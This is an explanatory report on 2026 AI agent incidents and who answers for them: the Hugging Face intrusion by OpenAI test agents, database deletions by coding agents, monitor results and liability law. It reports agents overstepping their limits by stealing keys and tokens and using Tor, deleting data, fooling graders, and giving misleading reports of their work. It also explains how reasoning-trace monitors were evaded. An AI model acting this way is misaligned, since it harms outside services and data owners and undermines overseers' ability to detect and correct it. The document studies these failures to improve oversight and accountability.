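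The search also missed a case because the AI agent Anthropic used to pick out the relevant transcripts overlooked another set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs, including the January incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

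The first scan produced more than seven million flags, and the four incidents comprised seven runs. No human team could have read all the flags, so the result depends on Claude having recognised serious misconduct by other versions of Claude. METR's review should provide a useful check on that.

AISI detected its incident partly by luck. Its agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving through Tor. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. But AISI had no monitoring designed for the test, so an agent that sent the same deceptive messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

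All three testers supervised their hacking tests less closely than everyday programming, even though these tests ran with safeguards switched off and were where an agent was most likely to attack someone. OpenAI's monitors covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the hacking tests. Anthropic had also focused its monitoring on internal coding agents.

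### Agents' reports and confessions

The easiest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it, but the answer is more text from the same model. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he then restored it. Dana's agent correctly reported that it had removed 41 tables but wrongly called them all unused. In both cases, the reliable evidence was in the database.

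An agent's transcript can also be false. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader. They abused the process that condenses long transcripts, put malicious code into the grader's environment and printed text meant to mislead it. OpenAI found little sign that they were also trying to deceive human reviewers.

After an agent causes serious damage, people often ask it why. The model then composes a new answer from the transcript and the question. Unless the harness has kept the reasoning trace, the model has no better evidence of its earlier reasons than an outsider does. This applies to the PocketOS agent's written confession, which listed the rules it had broken, and to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". Both texts spread widely because they read like admissions of guilt.

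Opus 4.7 gave very different answers about its authority when only the question had changed. In one exchange with Anthropic's researchers, it first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. The researchers then asked a more leading question, about who had granted the authority and what it should do if it could not say. It replied that it should have stopped as soon as it reached the real system, and it listed its own misdeeds.

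The answer also depends on which model is asked. Anthropic showed several models the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, told each that the work was its own, and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Mythos 5, which had actually done the work, admitted bias about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted it almost every time. Anthropic finds the newer models' frankness reassuring, though it warns that models may answer differently about their own actions. A full confession may therefore reflect how readily a model admits fault more than what happened when it acted.

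A confession can still give investigators leads. If an agent writes that it never checked which database a volume belonged to, they can search its tool calls for such a check. The PocketOS agent's account of the token and the command was credible because Crane and Railway both confirmed those details, but nobody can confirm its statement that it had guessed.

### Monitors that read reasoning traces

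A reasoning trace is better evidence than a confession because the model writes it before acting. It can also show a monitor, usually another language model, that an agent is planning something harmful before any tool call looks suspicious. After the July incidents, Anthropic tested two of its monitors on the transcripts. Its offline monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions after the event. Claude Code's auto mode judges each action before it runs, without seeing the reasoning.

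| Model in the incident | Offline monitor, which reads the reasoning | Auto mode, which does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm | Would have blocked 7% |

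Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to treat the attack as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. With the internal research model, by contrast, the harm was visible only in its reasoning, because its actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise.

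Neither a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning nor one that sees only its actions is enough alone. A company could run the same monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but an agent would have to make both its reasoning and its actions look innocent to avoid detection. Anthropic has added a second offline monitor for its internal use, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

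Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it writes in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and a reader could not tell from the traces which it had done.

Anthropic tries not to train on a model's reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. It found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on reasoning, and in April it froze its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system. When it later added a monitor to training, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Fewer alerts can therefore mean that a model is behaving better or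 that its reasoning reveals less, and a company needs evidence from the model's actions to tell which.

### Tracing an action to another organisation

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and reported the unknown attacker to law enforcement. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

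The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings. The stolen credentials that OpenAI reported to Hugging Face came from files that the agents had stored in an account on another service. Hugging Face had seen the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the agents had hidden these traces, the two investigations might have stayed separate for much longer.

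Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one Artifactory login, which made requests harder to trace because any of those sandboxes could have sent them. OpenAI also struggled to find every copy of the models involved. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, but then found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July.

The first remedy is to give every run its own identifier, tied to a credential that only that run can use. The company's name is not enough, and neither is the model's, because thousands of people may be using the same model at once. In the sample record, run 5521 has its own token, and the shop can look up which employee started it. An outside service can report a problem with the run using only the shop's name and the run number, without learning who the employee is.

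Signed delegation lets the outside service check that the run acts for the shop. The shop issues a token that names the principal, the run, the permitted operation and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and the shop cannot easily deny later that it issued the token. An internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), already lets a token name both a user and the program acting for that user, and list earlier programs in the chain. But a service that follows the standard must ignore those earlier programs when it decides whether to grant access. In Lee and Lee's stricter but untested design, every delegation carries a signature that leads back to the original organisation.

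A signature can be trusted only if its key is secret. In July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. They also found one of Hugging Face's signing keys and made valid tokens with it. Any service that received such a token would have followed its rules correctly and still traced the token to the wrong party. Signing keys, like the audit record, therefore have to be kept where no agent can read them.

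Standards for identifying agents are at an early stage. Earlier in 2026, NIST was still asking for public comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents, and how they could achieve non-repudiation. Existing standards for logins and tokens cover part of the problem, but they were written for people and for programs with fixed jobs. A standard for agents would also have to specify whether an identifier refers to a model, a product or a single run, and how long the organisation behind an agent must be able to say who was responsible for its actions.

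Identifiers also help most with agents that stay within the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used tokens that its users had exposed, so even a perfect identity system would at first have pointed to those users. An operator can trace an agent that uses someone else's credentials only if it logs every connection leaving its network and the run that made it. With such logs, OpenAI could have searched for connections to Hugging Face when the intrusion became public on 16 July.

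## Who answers for what an agent does

Even a complete audit record does not settle who has to pay when an agent's deletion was a mistake. Several parties usually contribute to the mistake. A user words the request, and the user's employer decides which agent to run and what it can access. Another company makes the agent product, including the harness and its approval settings. A model developer trains the model, and an infrastructure provider runs the database or server that executes the command.

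When Dana's agent deleted the finance team's table, the shop lost its own data, so its only legal question was whether it could recover the cost from a supplier. The PocketOS deletion also hurt outsiders, the car rental firms whose bookings disappeared for a weekend.

### The contracts behind one deletion

| Party | What it controlled | Where the contracts left the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user and employer) | Where it kept the token, what the agent could read, and whether a recent backup existed outside Railway | With PocketOS, as far as it had promised its customers a working service |
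| Cursor (agent product) | The harness, including which commands wait for approval | With the user, who bears all risks of using AI suggestions |
| Anthropic (model developer) | How the model reacts to a failed login or an unchecked guess | PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, since it used the model through Cursor |
| Railway (infrastructure) | What the token could do, and whether customers could undo a deletion | Usually with the customer, because hosting contracts tend to cap damages at recent fees |

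Cursor added its warning about AI suggestions to its terms in June 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*), ten months before the deletion. PocketOS could have argued that a clause about suggestions does not cover an agent's actions. Courts in many places also refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability for gross negligence. But a small company could easily spend more making those arguments than it had lost.

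A contract binds only the parties to it. The rental firms had not accepted Cursor's terms by using PocketOS, so those terms would not have stopped them from suing Cursor for carelessness. But courts often refuse damages for carelessness when the loss is purely financial and the two sides had no dealings with each other. The rental firms' realistic claim was against PocketOS, which controlled only some of the causes.

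No lawsuit seems to have followed. Crane blamed both Cursor's agent and Railway's API, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) interpreted Railway's reply as accepting some blame. After he got his data back, Crane wrote that he wanted to work with Railway on better tools.

### Agency law and its limits

The law of agency determines when one person's acts count as another's. Zhang and colleagues use the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law. That definition requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent's act can then bind the principal through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

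Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct. If Dana had told a human contractor to clean up the database, the contractor would have had actual authority to clean up the 40 leftover tables, but probably not a table that plainly belonged to the finance team.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. If a shop puts an assistant on its website and the assistant promises a refund, the customer may be able to hold the shop to that promise, even if the shop had privately forbidden such promises.

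Ratification is approval of an act after it is done, which makes the act count as authorised from the start. Dana did not ratify the loss of `refund_samples` by closing the task, because ratification requires knowledge of the important facts and the agent had told her that all 41 tables were unused.

An AI system fits these rules badly because it is not a legal person. It cannot agree to serve anyone, so it owes no duty of obedience or loyalty, and it has no money to pay damages. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal can sue the agent, and so can an outsider who relied on authority the agent claimed to have. When the agent is an AI, both can sue only the people and companies involved with it.

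The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This can be harder on users than agency law would be. A principal can usually disown a contract that a human agent made without actual or apparent authority, but a tool has no authority to exceed, so its acts count as the user's. The user's main defence is that they were careful and did not intend the result.

Courts also mostly compensate for losses, so Emily, whose agent deleted only promotional emails, would have nothing to recover.

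### Companies that blame the software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

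Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Because it rests on the airline's own carelessness rather than on agency law, it also leaves open whether a company is liable when it has been careful and its agent still makes a mistake.

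California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may no longer argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and a defendant can still make other arguments, including about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault lies with others.

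Suppose PocketOS had sued Cursor in California for $50,000. Cursor could not have avoided liability by arguing that the agent chose the deletion by itself. PocketOS would still have had to prove that Cursor was careless, because the California statute removes that defence without creating a new claim. If the court had put 40% of the fault on PocketOS for leaving a powerful token in a readable file, the award would have fallen to $30,000.

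### European rules on defects, logs and oversight

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability for some harms, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date.

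A victim must still show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a clause like Cursor's would not protect it against such a claim.

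But only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, the owner could have a claim. PocketOS would not have a claim even if it were a European company, and neither would Dana's shop.

The EU's AI Act deals with prevention and evidence instead of compensation. High-risk systems must record events automatically and allow people to oversee and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much, which is directly relevant to users who approve nearly every prompt. Companies that use such systems must assign competent people to watch them and must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

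None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, many agents will fall outside them, because the high-risk category depends on a system's purpose, not on how freely it can act. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while one that can delete a company's databases usually is not. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. That exemption would probably have covered OpenAI's July hacking exercises.

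### When the user agrees and the website does not

A shopper can authorise an agent to buy something on Amazon, but Amazon may not want the agent there. Courts have had to decide whose permission counts in a dispute over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that shops for its users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

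Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, supported Amazon's case. The court had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the ruling as allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) reports that a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

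The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the result depended on which computer contacted Amazon. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing the site, since the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In September the court rejected another request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

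The ruling does not mean that a user's consent always overrides a website's objection. The court decided only that Perplexity was probably not the one entering, not that Amazon had to admit the assistant. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent contacting a site directly from its developer's servers might get a different result, even if the user made the same request. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence).

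Their reasoning moves legal risk towards the user, because the opinion leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its customers. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal exposure those customers now have. A shopper whose agent does exactly what they asked could still be breaking a contract with the site, because they would have given the agent a permission that was not theirs to give.

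### Lawsuits after the 2026 incidents

California and a nonprofit law group have each sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face has not sued, and neither plaintiff is seeking damages on its behalf.

The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed first, on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST uses the new Civil Code section to block the defence that the agents acted alone. LASST wants court orders against further unauthorised access, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

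LASST avoids the problem that defeated Amazon because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their task itself, with no outside user involved. But LASST must also prove knowledge, and the new section does not supply it. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were behind the intrusion. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The June alert about the agents' conduct helps that argument because responders let the test continue, but it does not show that anyone knew the agents would attack Hugging Face.

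LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the intrusion. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so LASST's argument has some chance, though the staff time is only distantly connected to the hacking.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026)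 adds that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. No court has tested these allegations.

Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and by that count, misleading a million people would bring penalties of $5 billion. The injunction may matter more than either penalty, since it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

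In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri's reply that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's incidents support his factual claim. His complaint about enforcement is fair, but it is a weak legal defence because courts can find a common practice careless.

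Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state had filed in June, before the intrusion. Fifteen states jointly demanded more transparency. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office mistakenly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had released.

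As of early December, no regulator appears to have fined anyone over the agent incidents of 2026, and no court appears to have awarded compensation. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, but it did so as the exchange that held their money. No lawsuit seems to have followed Anthropic's or AISI's tests. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and knew of no real-world harm. Without such harm, a civil claim would have little to recover.

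### Where the loss should fall

One proposal is to hold the companies that deploy agents liable for what the agents do. These companies choose the agents' permissions, know what their own data is worth and profit from the agents' work. A company that had to pay for its agents' mistakes would have a reason to give each agent an account with limited permissions and to keep backups.

However, deployers often lack the information to do this well. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete volumes, and a firm of its size cannot test how a new model behaves when a login fails. Contracts already leave most losses with deployers, and that did not prevent the deletions. Leaving losses with deployers also gives their suppliers less reason to fix a dangerous default.

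Developers could prevent many accidents at once. If a model tends to search for credentials when it gets stuck, only its developer can retrain it, and the correction reaches every customer. Models given the same tasks and tools overstep at different rates, so developers evidently have some control over how often this happens, and liability would reward those who used that control.

A developer can object that it does not see the customer's account or data, or know that a backup is missing. A mistaken command that does nothing in a sandbox can ruin a company when run on its live systems. If developers had to pay whenever such a command did damage, they would charge careful customers for the carelessness of others, or refuse to let agents do anything valuable. Comparative fault partly answers this objection by reducing what a careless customer can recover. But a court must then work out what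 each party did, and the records it needs are often missing.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a company was careless. Under a negligence rule, a company owes nothing for harm its agents cause if it took every precaution that was worth its cost. In the first section's model, a company's agents perform 10,000 tasks a year and cause $100,000 of losses. If all those losses fall on outsiders and each task earns the company $8, the company makes $80,000 a year while outsiders lose $100,000. Strict liability would make the company pay the $100,000, so it would have to make its agents safer or use fewer of them.

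The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful work along with harmful work. The company would pay for all of the harm its agent causes, even though much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it. A small developer might be unable to insure against losses that nobody can yet estimate. People who expected full compensation might also neglect their backups, unless courts reduced awards to those who did.

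These objections are weaker for hacking tests with the safeguards switched off. English law has long made landowners pay when something dangerous they brought onto their land escapes and damages a neighbour's property, even if the neighbour can't prove carelessness. No court has extended that rule to an AI agent, and it traditionally covers physical damage, not stolen data. But the reasoning fits the Hugging Face intrusion well. OpenAI chose the model, the task and the containment, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame, and Hugging Face had no say in the test.
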